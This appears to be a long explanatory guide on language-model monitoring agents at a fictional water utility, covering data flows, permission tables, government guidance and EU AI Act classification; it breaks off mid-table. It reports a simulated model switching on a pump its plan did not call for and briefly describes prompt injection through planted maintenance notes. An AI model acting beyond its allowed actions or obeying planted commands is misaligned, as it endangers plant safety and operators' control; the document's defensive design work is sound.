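# AI agents that monitor critical infrastructure: setting their limits and assuring their reports

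## What a monitoring agent is and where it sits in an industrial plant

Operators of power, water and other essential services run their pumps, valves and switchgear through operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that measure or control physical equipment, as opposed to business IT such as e-mail and payroll. OT produces far more measurements than anyone reads. A monitoring agent is a system that uses a language model (AI that produces text and code from written instructions) to decide which of this data to query, analyse the results and write reports. It does not start or stop any equipment. People read its reports and decide whether to act.

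In the water sector, "agentic AI" often means a system that acts on the plant itself. *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (Chandrasekeran, 2025), a white paper for the International Water Association, gives an example of each kind of AI: traditional AI predicts a pipe failure, generative AI drafts the incident report, and agentic AI adjusts the pump schedules in real time. A monitoring agent plans its work as these agentic systems do, but it produces only text.

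### The worked example

From here on, we use a fictional water utility as an example, and all figures about it are illustrative. The utility has 40 pumping stations with 200 pumps in total. Its historian, a database that stores time-stamped measurements from industrial equipment, holds 6,000 tags. A tag is the named record of one measured or computed value, such as the discharge pressure of one pump. Each station has about 150 tags, too many for one person to look through at the start of a shift.

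The utility's agent delivers a report at 06:00 each day with 20 figures on pump condition, pressure excursions (periods when the pressure left its permitted range), energy use and data gaps. The shift supervisor uses it to run the day's operations, and the maintenance planner uses it to decide which pumps a crew should open up. Once a month, a summary goes to the regulator.

### From the pipe to the office

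A transmitter on the outlet pipe of a pump converts the pressure into an electric current, commonly between 4 and 20 milliamps. A controller in the pumping station converts the current back into a pressure. If the transmitter covers 0 to 10 bar, for example, 12 milliamps corresponds to 5 bar. The controller can also act on the value immediately, for instance by stopping the pump. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system operators use to monitor and control dispersed equipment, collects the value every few seconds and displays it in the control room. The historian stores it. A copy then passes through the industrial DMZ, a buffer network that carries all permitted traffic between the control network and the business network, to the computers that planners and managers use.

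Information can be lost or distorted each time it passes from one system to the next. If SCADA collects a value every ten seconds, a two-second pressure spike may leave no trace. Many historians save space by storing a new value only when it differs from the last stored value by a set margin. Suppose a technician fits a transmitter with a range of 0 to 16 bar, but nobody updates the controller, which still converts the signal using the old range of 0 to 10 bar. The controller will report 5 bar when the pipe is at 8, and every system further up will show 5 as well.

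Engineers describe this chain with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment and networks into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the business at the top. In December 2025, nine bodies led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote joint guidance on AI in OT. The guidance gives examples of AI use at each level.

| Level | Typical equipment | AI uses in the joint guidance | At the fictional utility |
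|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Pressure transmitter on a pump outlet |
| 1: Local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state | Controller in each pumping station |
| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | Early detection of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators | Control room displays |
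| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Historians, production management systems | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | Historian with 6,000 tags |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office and corporate IT | Agents and language models for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data | Monitoring agent and its readers |

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the OT network. A plant may have reasons to depart from this practice. The fictional utility follows it by running its agent at Level 4 on historian data that has already left the control network. This works for a daily report, which can wait a few minutes for its data. A controller that has to stop a pump needs its data without that delay and must respond the same way every time, which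 a language model usually does not.

### One run, step by step

At 05:15 a scheduler, which is ordinary software, starts the run. Elsewhere, an alarm or a typed question might start it. The scheduler gives the language model a standing instruction to report on the past 24 hours, a description of the 20 figures, and a list of the tools the model may use.

The model then writes a plan. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025), which describes a software framework for agents from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives an example for a wind farm with mock data. A user asked which turbines had underperformed over the past two weeks and needed maintenance. The six-step plan was to turn "past two weeks" into dates, fetch 1,680 turbine readings, fetch 336 wind speeds, look up performance thresholds, calculate a ranking, and write the maintenance report. The model added wind speed without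 being asked, which was sensible because a turbine that produces little in calm weather may have nothing wrong with it. Osprey writes the whole plan before it calls any tool, so that a person can inspect and change it. Many other agents choose one step at a time, based on the previous result.

A language model can only produce text, so it needs other software to query a database. It produces a tool call, which is a structured request for that software to do something, such as run a query. For the utility, one tool call specifies a tag, a start time, an end time and the desired interval. A query broker, which is ordinary software between the agent and the data, checks, limits and logs the request and passes it on.

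The tool call returns rows, each with a time, a value and usually a mark for the quality of the reading. The agent software adds them to the text that the model processes next. Suppose the discharge pressure at Station 17 has no values between 02:10 and 03:40. The agent can then make another tool call, one that nobody wrote in advance, to check whether the station's other tags stopped at the same time. If they all did, the communications link probably failed. If only the pressure readings stopped, the transmitter is the more likely cause.

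The agent uses code to calculate averages, totals and comparisons. Engineers may have written and checked that code beforehand, or the model may write it when needed, as it did in the wind-farm example. The model should not produce the figures without code, because it can write a plausible but wrong number as easily as a correct one. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents coordinate validated analysis software and leave the numerical work to it.

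The model then drafts sentences around the results, and ordinary software delivers the finished report at 06:00.

Such a run replaces work that a person would otherwise do by hand. *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System* (2026), on batteries in power distribution networks, lists the steps: find the right view of the data, select the right point in the network and the right time window, write the database filters, aggregate the records, compare the values with operating limits, and turn the numbers into an engineering assessment. An agent, like a person, can go wrong at any of these steps, and a reader who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which tag or time window lies behind it.

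### How it differs from a dashboard, a script, a detector and a chatbot

The gap at Station 17 shows how an agent differs from other monitoring tools. A fixed dashboard would display a broken line and leave the operator to notice it. A scheduled script would run the same queries as yesterday and average whatever values remained, unless its programmer had planned for gaps. A conventional anomaly detector, which learns or calculates a normal range and flags departures from it, might flag the gap but would not check the neighbouring tags. A chatbot that answers one question could explain the gap if somebody asked about it. The agent runs unattended, finds the gap as it works and decides what to query next.

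Xia (2026), in the Stuttgart dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes more generally between automata and autonomous systems. An automaton follows predefined rules in a closed and predictable environment, while an autonomous system works with partly unpredictable input and reasons at run time towards an objective. By these definitions, the script is an automaton and the monitoring agent is autonomous only in its enquiries.

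Freedom of enquiry has a price, and Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, measured it. They work for GE Vernova, which makes control systems for gas turbines, and they built an assistant that traces which signals in a plant's control logic can cause an emergency shutdown. In an early version the language model chose its own sequence of tool calls. They later replaced this with fixed query plans for eight types of question, and compared the two versions on 40 questions, with three runs of each:

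| | Agent chooses its queries | Fixed query plans |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness score, judged by a language model | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Response time, 95th percentile | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Overlap of retrieved items between runs (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The agent made between 0 and 31 database calls per question, so it occasionally answered without retrieving anything. The questions came from templates built around a single alarm, and no human checked the scores. The correctness figures therefore deserve less weight than the overlap and timing figures, which need no judge. Fu and Gabriel recommend using a fixed plan wherever engineers can list the valid operations beforehand, and agents only where they cannot.

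This rule is awkward for the fictional utility. Most of its 20 figures are the same measures every morning, and a script could calculate them. The agent is useful for follow-up questions, such as why Station 17 stopped sending data, whether a rise in one pump's energy use coincides with a fall in its flow, and which of six odd readings the planner should care about.

### What is in use so far

A search found no published account by a power or water utility of a monitoring agent in daily service, though such agents may well exist. Regulators are only now asking how utilities use AI. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of all their uses of AI within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Oliver Grievson, who chairs the steering committee of the association's digital water programme, wrote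 in a foreword to Chandrasekeran's paper that water companies were beginning to explore agentic AI "in basic ways".

The best accounts by operators come from particle accelerators, which, like a utility, have a control system, an archive of measurements and equipment that must keep running. Du and colleagues report that an agent at the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois investigated timeouts in the controllers behind the beam position monitors. A timeout removes the affected monitors from the feedback that steadies the beam. The agent searched two years of archived data, counted each unit's failures, separated passing glitches from real faults and picked out the worst units for repair at the next maintenance stop. The utility's maintenance planner wants a very similar survey. A system expert checked the procedure, and the staff then packaged it so that anyone can repeat the survey on request.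 Most of the accelerator deployment is read-only. The staff found the survey useful enough to keep, but its accuracy is unknown because Du and colleagues do not report how often the agent mistook glitches for faults or faults for glitches.

Hellert and colleagues put Osprey into the control room of the Advanced Light Source in California. In one task, the agent had to find the highest and lowest settings of a group of magnet devices over three days, then take a measurement while moving the devices through that range. It had to find the right channels among more than 10,000, fetch the history, write the analysis code and draw a plot. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would need a couple of hours to prepare such a task. The agent went beyond monitoring when it moved parts of the machine, and the system requires human approval for all such steps. This is one successful run, reported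 by the people who built the software. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025), on the same deployment, explains that the task was chosen because procedures of this kind are complex enough to need custom scripts but too rare for anyone to build a dedicated tool.

The nearest case in an essential service is Fu and Gabriel's assistant, which comes from a vendor and is in use at two gas power plants, where engineers consult it after shutdowns and alarms. It has a read-only connection to the alarm server and the historian. Site policy forbids data to leave the plant, so the language model runs on a server on the premises instead of in its usual place on the business network. In a replay of a shutdown from October 2025, the assistant traced the alarm to a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions. A separate analysis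 of historian data showed that the valve had not moved when the command fell from 100 to 40, since its measured position stayed near 97. Fu and Gabriel have no measurements of the assistant's effect on operators' response times. The deployed version uses fixed query plans and no longer chooses its own queries, so it falls outside the definition of a monitoring agent.

In both the photon source's survey and the power plants' assistant, an agent first chose its own steps, and engineers later turned that work into a fixed procedure. These two cases suggest, though they don't prove, that part of an agent's work will move into ordinary software as people come to understand it.

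Other systems are not yet in daily use. The battery monitoring system ran against a simulation with real hardware attached. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026), written for Jordan, uses a small language model on a local computer to write assessments of a water network's health. It also raises a problem for any water utility with planned outages, because the agent has to tell a scheduled interruption of supply from an unexpected loss of pressure, and the pressure readings alone may look the same. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) sets out four levels of help for analysts who monitor machinery, from looking up knowledge to writing maintenance reports automatically. The paper accepts automatic reports only for well-understood, repetitive faults,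 a narrower scope than that of the utility's 06:00 report, and only after field tests in which analysts verify the reports.

### Critical errors

A critical error is a wrong or missing statement in a report that could lead a competent reader to an unsafe or unlawful act or omission. Two examples from the fictional utility follow.

One night, discharge pressure at Station 12 falls below the minimum for 35 minutes. The agent queries the tag of a neighbouring pump by mistake and writes in the morning report, "Discharge pressure at Station 12 stayed above the minimum all night." The supervisor would have ordered water samples if the report had been correct, because low pressure can draw contaminated groundwater into a leaking main.

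In the other instance, the pressure transmitter at Station 31 sends nothing for nine hours. The report contains no false sentence, but it omits the gap. The monthly summary therefore omits it too, and the utility fails to tell the regulator about a gap that its licence requires it to declare.

A misspelt station name or an energy total that is off by half a percent is not a critical error unless it leads to something unsafe or unlawful. A competent reader, such as a supervisor, will reject a discharge pressure of minus 40 bar, so the errors to worry about are the believable ones. Fu and Gabriel encountered such errors when they first asked an image-reading model to reconstruct a plant's control logic from a 6,979-page printout. The results from single pages looked plausible enough for the team to continue, but only about half of the connections extracted from the whole document were correct.

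### Four ways to do harm

An agent that only reads can still disturb the plant. Every query takes capacity from a database or network that operators may need at the same time, and an agent that makes 31 calls when its designers expected three can slow both. In a fictional example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, collecting data for the AI system must not take the network above 80% of its bandwidth.

A monitoring agent can mislead people, and its critical errors are of this kind. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that fabricated but plausible output can lead to unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and halted production. They also warn that, over time, operators can come to rely on the AI, miss what it misses, and lose the skill of running equipment without it.

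The agent can disclose data that attackers want. Together, its queries, logs and reports can show which pumps matter, which are weak and when demand peaks. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that groups linked to states and to organised crime have been stealing configuration files and alarm data to learn enough about physical processes to disrupt them. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems and so has an interest in the warning. CISA and ASD's ACSC make a similar point about engineering documents, which stay useful to an attacker for years.

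Finally, the agent can give an attacker a way in. It holds credentials and a connection to operational data, and whoever takes over the agent gains both. An attacker may not need to break into the agent's computer to do this. A language model receives data and instructions as the same kind of text, so it may follow a command planted in a maintenance note or an alarm description. This attack is called prompt injection.

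## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

An attacker who takes over an agent can do whatever the agent may do, and an honest mistake by the agent reaches just as far. The utility therefore has to settle what its agent may do before anyone builds it. Everything an agent could do falls into one of five action classes:

- Read: fetch data through the query broker, such as last night's discharge pressure at Station 12.
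- Analyse: calculate and compare, using data the agent has already fetched.
- Report: put a finding in front of a person or pass it to other software.
- Initiate work: cause people to do something, for example by issuing a work order or requesting a water sample.
- Control equipment: change how the plant runs or how it protects itself. Stopping a pump belongs here, and so does silencing an alarm.

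For each class of action, the utility decides whether the agent may act freely, needs a person's approval or may not act at all. For example, the agent may be allowed to fetch hundreds of readings a night without asking but need a signature for even one work order.

### Why a single level of autonomy does not work

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. An older scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, had a single set of ten levels from manual to automatic. The 2000 model grades four functions separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A plant might collect readings and calculate trends automatically, leave the decision to an engineer, and have a technician turn the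 valve by hand.

Acquiring information corresponds to the class "read", analysing it to "analyse", and acting to "control equipment". Initiating work and reporting are harder to place. A report contains the results of analysis, but whoever writes it also chooses what to leave out. When the utility's agent picks one of six odd readings to show the planner, it has already made part of the planner's decision.

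Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The utility's shift supervisor used to scroll through pressure trends at the start of each shift and now reads 20 figures. That saves time, but the supervisor sees less of the plant and must now judge whether the figures are right.

Single scales are still popular. *Data Agents* (2026) ranks agents that work with data from L0 to L5, based on the levels for self-driving cars. At L3 an agent builds and runs its own data pipelines under human supervision, and at L4 it needs neither supervision nor explicit instructions. The utility's agent fits no single level. Nobody watches its queries at 05:15, so its data reading looks like L4, but a person has to sign the monthly summary to the regulator, and the agent may not touch a pump. A scale like this can help a buyer compare products, but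 the maintenance planner could not tell from "approved to L3" whether the agent may issue a work order.

Counting automated functions has a similar weakness. Xia cites an international standard that defines the degree of automation as the share of a system's functions that run automatically. By that measure, letting an agent silence alarms adds as much automation as letting it fetch temperatures, because each is one function.

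### What the official guidance permits

Two guidance documents from government cyber security agencies apply most directly to these decisions. In one of them, the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They cite the risk of fabricated output and doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. "Safety" here means physical safety, which includes deciding whether to keep running a pump with an overheating bearing or dismiss a low-pressure alarm as false. The agencies offer no test results to support this judgement, and following the guidance is voluntary. But nine agencies signed it, and a utility that ignored it would have to explain why if there were an accident.

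They are less strict about control in general. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For passive systems, which only make recommendations, they suggest feeding those recommendations into the plant's existing process for approving changes. One of their examples, a maintenance system with read-only access to OT data, is much like the utility's agent.

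The other document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* from ASD's ACSC, was published by six agencies from five countries in May 2026. It covers agents in IT environments but also addresses operators of critical infrastructure, and refers them to the OT guidance for governance. Its general advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

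Taken literally, this could rule out monitoring agents altogether, because almost everything they need to read could count as sensitive. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams as highly valuable to attackers. They add that measurements such as pressures and flows can reveal patterns of activity, and that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage.

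The agencies probably did not mean that. All six also signed the OT guidance, which allows for language models that work on exported OT data. The agentic guidance also gives detailed advice on human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents only did harmless things. This argument isn't conclusive, because agencies sometimes give safety advice to people they expect to ignore their main recommendation. But the warning about access is against broad access, which leaves room for narrow access.

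A workable reading therefore has one condition about data and another about risk. The data condition is that the agent should read only the measurements it needs and no engineering documents. Even a list of 6,000 tags with station names and equipment types is very nearly an asset inventory, so the utility should give the agent only the tags behind its 20 figures and the neighbouring tags it needs for follow-up questions. Fu and Gabriel's assistant would fail the data condition because it reads control logic, even though it runs on site.

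The condition about risk is harder to meet. A report that helps a supervisor decide whether to take water samples is low-risk only if the SCADA low-pressure alarm reaches the control room regardless of what the report contains, and someone is required to respond to the alarm. Without the alarm, a safety decision would depend on text written by a language model.

On this reading, the fictional utility may run its agent. Neither document states this reading explicitly, and a cautious security officer could reasonably insist on the literal one. The utility should write down which reading it adopted and who agreed to it.

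### Research on wider autonomy

Some researchers want to let agents do more. Karl Löwenmark and colleagues, in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested an agent on vibration data from a paper machine. Conventional monitoring systems of this kind raise so many false alarms that analysts find fewer than 20% of them informative. The paper's four levels of assistance are as follows:

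1. The agent looks up past cases and helps to manage alarms and reports.
2. It diagnoses a fault when an analyst asks.
3. It raises or checks alarms unprompted, and an analyst confirms them.
4. It writes maintenance reports for well-understood, repetitive faults, such as those in cables and sensors.

The first two levels need only reading and analysis, and the third adds reporting. The fourth comes close to initiating work, and it is the one the paper requires to be field-tested first. Restricting this level by type of fault is useful because a utility could let an agent report a dead transmitter automatically and still require an analyst for a worn bearing.

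In the main test, the agent had to diagnose a fault from sensor recordings supplied day by day. It also received the most similar recordings from other parts of the machine, with analysts' past notes on them. Counting partly correct answers, its diagnosis matched the analysts' note in 92 of 130 cases (71%). Fixed rules using the same retrieved recordings reached 36%. Another language model graded the diagnoses. A human analyst who reviewed the first ten cases accepted two diagnoses that the model had marked wrong.

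The researchers also ran the agent on 20 cases in which a part had just been replaced, so most signals were healthy. It raised one false alarm and reached a wrong conclusion in four cases. All four involved a suspected sensor or cable fault, the type of fault Löwenmark and colleagues propose to automate first. Their choice is defensible because an unnecessary cable check costs little. But the utility should use an agent that is right in about seven cases out of ten only to help sort alarms, and should not let it send out crews.

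In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) let agents help control a plant, though only in simulation. When ordinary software detects a fault, a language model chooses a state for the plant to move to, and another call to the model proposes the commands or settings to get there. A simulator runs the proposal, and ordinary software checks the result against operating limits, a maximum recovery time and the plant's interlocks (automatic rules that block dangerous combinations of actions). If the proposal fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. If nothing passes in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

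Two small language models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, were tested on two simulated plants. On a mixing unit with four tanks and five types of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. On a chemical reactor with three types of fault, they succeeded in 28 and 23 of 30 runs, respectively. Runs that ended with the conventional fallback counted as failures, so a failed run did not necessarily endanger the simulated plant.

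When the main pump of the mixing unit was degraded, GPT-4o-mini ordered everything the plan required but also switched on the main pump, which the plan did not call for. Of its 184 activations in those runs, 71 were unwanted. Vyas and colleagues attribute such errors to the model adding its own common sense to a formal plan, and they recommend restricting it to the equipment that the chosen plan allows. Likewise, if a monitoring agent must not issue work orders, the utility should give it no tool that issues them, because the agent might not follow an instruction in the prompt.

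These results are encouraging but narrow. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 6%. The monitoring software also identified each fault for the agents, so they did not have to diagnose it. Larger and newer models would probably avoid some of the mistakes, but they would not help with a fault that the simulator lacks, and Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot test a response to a new kind of fault. With GPT-4.1-mini, a run took 33 seconds on average for the mixing unit and 52 for the reactor, which is fast enough for slow processes but far too slow for equipment that has to react in milliseconds.

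One argument for giving agents wider autonomy is that human operators are imperfect too. Vyas and colleagues describe operators who face floods of alarms with incomplete evidence, on shifts where expertise varies. Xia argues that language-model agents can automate work that conventional systems cannot, because they interpret a task and coordinate the necessary software as they go. Waiting for approval can also do harm. If a water main bursts at night, the street floods until somebody answers the phone. An agent might one day be safer than a tired operator where the process is slow, the action is easy to undo and independent software checks every command.

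This argument for autonomy is weak for operating pumps and valves, where the utility would be most tempted to use it. Engineers can write down in advance what should happen when a main bursts, so under Fu and Gabriel's rule a fixed procedure should do that job. At this utility, the cases that nobody can list in advance are mostly questions about data, so the argument is strong for reading and analysing data and reasonable for some kinds of report.

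### How a read-only agent gains influence

An agent with no connection to any pump can still cause one to stop, most simply through the people who read its reports. For example, the agent reports a rising bearing temperature at Station 22, and the supervisor takes the pump out of service. Reports are meant to prompt such action, and this causes trouble only if nobody checks the pump or its data first. A reassuring report can also affect what people do, by leading them to leave work undone, as the false statement about Station 12 showed.

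Other software may also start to use the report. Suppose an engineer has the pump-scheduling program import the daily energy figures to choose which pumps run that night. A wrong figure now changes which pumps run, even though the agent's access is still read-only and nobody decided to let it control equipment. ASD's ACSC describes a similar change in a fictional scenario where other agents come to rely on a purchasing agent's output and trust it implicitly, which makes the damage worse when an attacker gains control of the purchasing agent.

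Approval can also become a formality. Suppose an agent drafts work orders for a planner to approve. In the first week, the planner checks the trend behind each draft. By the third month, 40 drafts arrive every morning, and because most have been fine, the planner selects them all and clicks "approve". The procedure still requires approval, but in practice the agent is now initiating work without review.

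We can find all of these cases by tracing each of the agent's outputs to the first thing that people or machines do differently because of it, including anything they stop doing. If no person or system checks the output against information that did not come from the agent before that change happens, the output should be put in the same class as the change and follow the same rules.

The energy figures fail the test because they affect the pumps without any check, so importing them counts as controlling equipment. The utility can fix this by having the scheduling program calculate energy use directly from the historian. The work orders pass only if the planner opens the trends instead of approving the orders in bulk. The pressure figures pass because the SCADA alarm works independently of the agent. They would fail if the utility later switched off the alarm on the grounds that the agent already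 covers low pressure.

The check has to be independent of the agent's query. At Station 12 the agent had queried the wrong pump, so a chart in the same report would have shown that pump's pressure and matched the false sentence.

New people and programs may start using the report without anyone asking the agent's owner. The utility should therefore keep a list of every person and program that uses the report, and repeat the test whenever the list grows.

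### The utility's decisions

ASD's ACSC recommends sorting an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and how far they can be reversed. The table below replaces likelihood with the time available to catch a mistake, because nobody has yet measured how often the utility's new agent makes one.

| Class | Action | Consequence if wrong | Reversibility | Time to catch it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
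| Read | Query a listed tag, within the broker's limits | Wrong figure, wasted capacity | Full: the query changes nothing in the plant | Until someone acts on the report | Free |
| Read | Query a tag that is not on the list | Data exposed without need | None once the data has leaked | None after a leak | Needs approval |
| Read | Open control logic or network diagrams | Useful to attackers for years | None once the data has leaked | None after a leak | Forbidden |
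| Analyse | Calculate from data already fetched | Wrong figure | Full: run it again | Until someone acts on the report | Free |
| Report | Send the 06:00 report to the supervisor and planner | Missed fault or missed water samples | Partial: a correction may come after the decision | Minutes to hours | Free, while SCADA alarms work independently |
| Report | Send the monthly summary to the regulator | False or incomplete declaration | Partial: the utility can correct it, but the first version stays on file | Several days before the deadline | Needs approval |
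| Initiate work | Draft a pump inspection | Planner's time | Full: delete the draft | Until the planner issues it | Free |
| Initiate work | Issue a pump inspection | Wasted visit, pump out of service | Good until the crew starts | Hours to days | Needs approval |
| Initiate work | Request an extra water sample | Wasted trip and laboratory fee | Good until the sampler leaves | About an hour | Needs approval |
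| Initiate work | Cancel or postpone planned maintenance | Pump failure | None once the pump has failed | Weeks, but nothing prompts anyone to look | Forbidden |
| Control equipment | Silence an alarm or change its limit | Operators miss a real event | The limit can be restored, the missed event cannot | Perhaps none | Forbidden |
| Control equipment | Start or stop a pump, or change a setting | Low pressure, burst main, contaminated water | The pump can be restarted, but contaminated water may already have reached customers | Seconds to minutes | Forbidden |

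Actions in the same class can need different permissions. The agent may draft an inspection order but not issue it, because a bad draft wastes a minute of the planner's time, while a bad order takes a pump out of service. Requesting a water sample and cancelling maintenance both change people's work, but cancelling maintenance removes a precaution, so a mistake there can ruin a pump. A mistaken sample request only adds an unneeded precaution, which costs money.

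Letting the agent send the 06:00 report without review is the most debatable decision. An engineer could check each report first, but somebody would have to start work at five, and the supervisor would wait longer to learn what happened overnight. The utility accepts the risk of an unchecked report because the supervisor can also consult the SCADA screens and alarms. If the alarms were unreliable, the utility would have to change this decision.

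ASD's ACSC advises that designers or operators decide when an action needs approval. If the agent only had to ask when it was unsure, it could act without approval when it was confident but wrong. At the utility, managers set the verdicts, and ordinary software enforces them through the agent's credentials and the tools it receives. The agent cannot change its own permissions or the list of tags.

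### Widening and narrowing the scope

ASD's ACSC recommends giving an agent little access and autonomy at first, increasing both in steps, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to increase or reduce them. It sets no thresholds, so each utility needs to set its own.

The utility should widen the agent's scope one row at a time. The best candidate is requesting an extra water sample, because a wrong request wastes a trip but endangers nobody. Before the agent may send these requests on its own, the supervisor should spend six months approving or rejecting them, and write down the reason for each rejection. Those months should include some difficult nights, such as a storm or a planned outage, because a quiet period would be weak evidence that the agent's requests are sound. The utility would then allow the agent at most two requests a night and notify the supervisor, who can cancel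 them. The supervisor must also keep ordering samples after low-pressure alarms, whether or not the agent has requested any. Otherwise people may assume the water is safe because the agent has not requested a sample.

The utility should also have a reason to widen the agent's scope. If a supervisor spends ten seconds approving a request twice a week, the utility gains almost nothing by removing that step. A new model with better test scores is not a sufficient reason either, because the six months of evidence came from the old model.

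Narrowing should be quicker and need fewer people. Any shift supervisor should be able to withdraw a permission at once, while granting one takes the signatures of operations, maintenance and security. Some events should lead to narrowing without any discussion:

- someone finds a critical error in a report
- an independent alarm that backs up the report goes out of service
- new software starts to use the agent's output
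- the planner starts approving drafts without opening them
- the agent's queries depart from their usual pattern.

Software can detect some of these and automatically cut the agent's permissions, as ASD's ACSC recommends for unexpected behaviour. Only a person should be able to restore those permissions. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to methods without AI. The plant can do this only if its fallback, the method for continuing the same monitoring without the agent, is ready to use.

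The utility rarely has to switch off the whole agent. After the error at Station 12, for example, it could use a fixed script instead of the agent to produce the pressure figures, and have an operator compare them with the SCADA trends each morning. The agent would keep handling the energy figures and data gaps once someone had checked that the same mistake had not affected them.

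## Finding out which rules apply

The utility has to follow the laws that apply to its agent as well as the limits it sets itself. These laws affect where operational data may go and what evidence the utility must be able to produce. Which laws apply depends on the country, the industry and how people use the reports, so the same agent may be lightly regulated at one operator and heavily regulated at another.

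### The EU AI Act

Suppose the fictional utility is in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists uses that are high-risk. Point 2 of the annex covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The utility has to work out whether its agent is a safety component.

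The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, changed the definition of that term in July 2026. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as user assistance, service efficiency or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

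Recital 55 of the Act makes it harder for a water utility to tell whether its agent is high-risk. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves. This one, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. One of its two examples is "systems for monitoring water pressure". Several of the agent's 20 figures are about pressure, so on a literal reading the agent is high-risk.

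The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrows the example to an AI system used "as a pressure sensor" in a pressure monitoring system. The Commission would exclude systems that only inform or support people and do not directly protect the infrastructure. It would also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Both points help the utility, because its agent reads copies of measurements and its SCADA alarm reports low pressure without the agent.

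Other parts of the draft are less helpful. One of the six safety functions the Commission lists is detecting maintenance needs that may directly lead to physical harm if neglected. The utility's maintenance planner uses the agent's figures to decide which pumps to open up.

The European Commission's examples do not settle the matter either. Its web page *Critical Infrastructure* classes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline as not high-risk, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. Anomaly detection in power-grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown, but not when a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only adds information to the decision. Many real systems fit both descriptions. The Commission is probably distinguishing systems that operators depend on from those they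 could do without, but it does not say so.

The guidelines are also provisional. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before lawmakers adopted the new definition, and a search in early October found no final version. Under the draft, whether something is a safety component depends mainly on its protective function, while the amended law gives equal weight to the danger its failure would cause. A utility should assess its agent against both criteria.

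### Classifying the utility's agent

With the permissions described above, the agent is probably not high-risk. It reports at 06:00 on the previous 24 hours, which is too late to protect anyone from most of what happened overnight. If it omits a loss of pressure, the SCADA alarm will already have alerted the control room.

This argument is weakest for the pressure figures, because the supervisor may order water samples in response to the report, and those samples protect people's health. If the utility intends the report to warn of possible contamination, the agent arguably has a safety purpose even though the alarm exists.

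The utility's descriptions of the agent therefore matter. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use under its own name is also a provider. If the utility builds its own agent, the utility's documents count, and an intranet page promising that the agent "keeps our water safe overnight" would be evidence that the agent is intended for safety.

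Annex III can cover a system even if a supervisor reads its reports. The European Commission writes that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it has no effect on whether Annex III covers that purpose.

The utility's size and status might help keep its system outside point 2. In the Commission's draft, point 2 applies only to operators that a member state has identified as critical entities under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system at an operator without that status falls outside point 2. But point 2 itself does not mention this status, and a court could disagree with the Commission, so the utility should not rely on this argument alone.

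The classification could change as follows:

| Change at the utility | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Managers switch off the low-pressure alarm because the agent covers it | High-risk: if the agent fails, contaminated water could go unnoticed |
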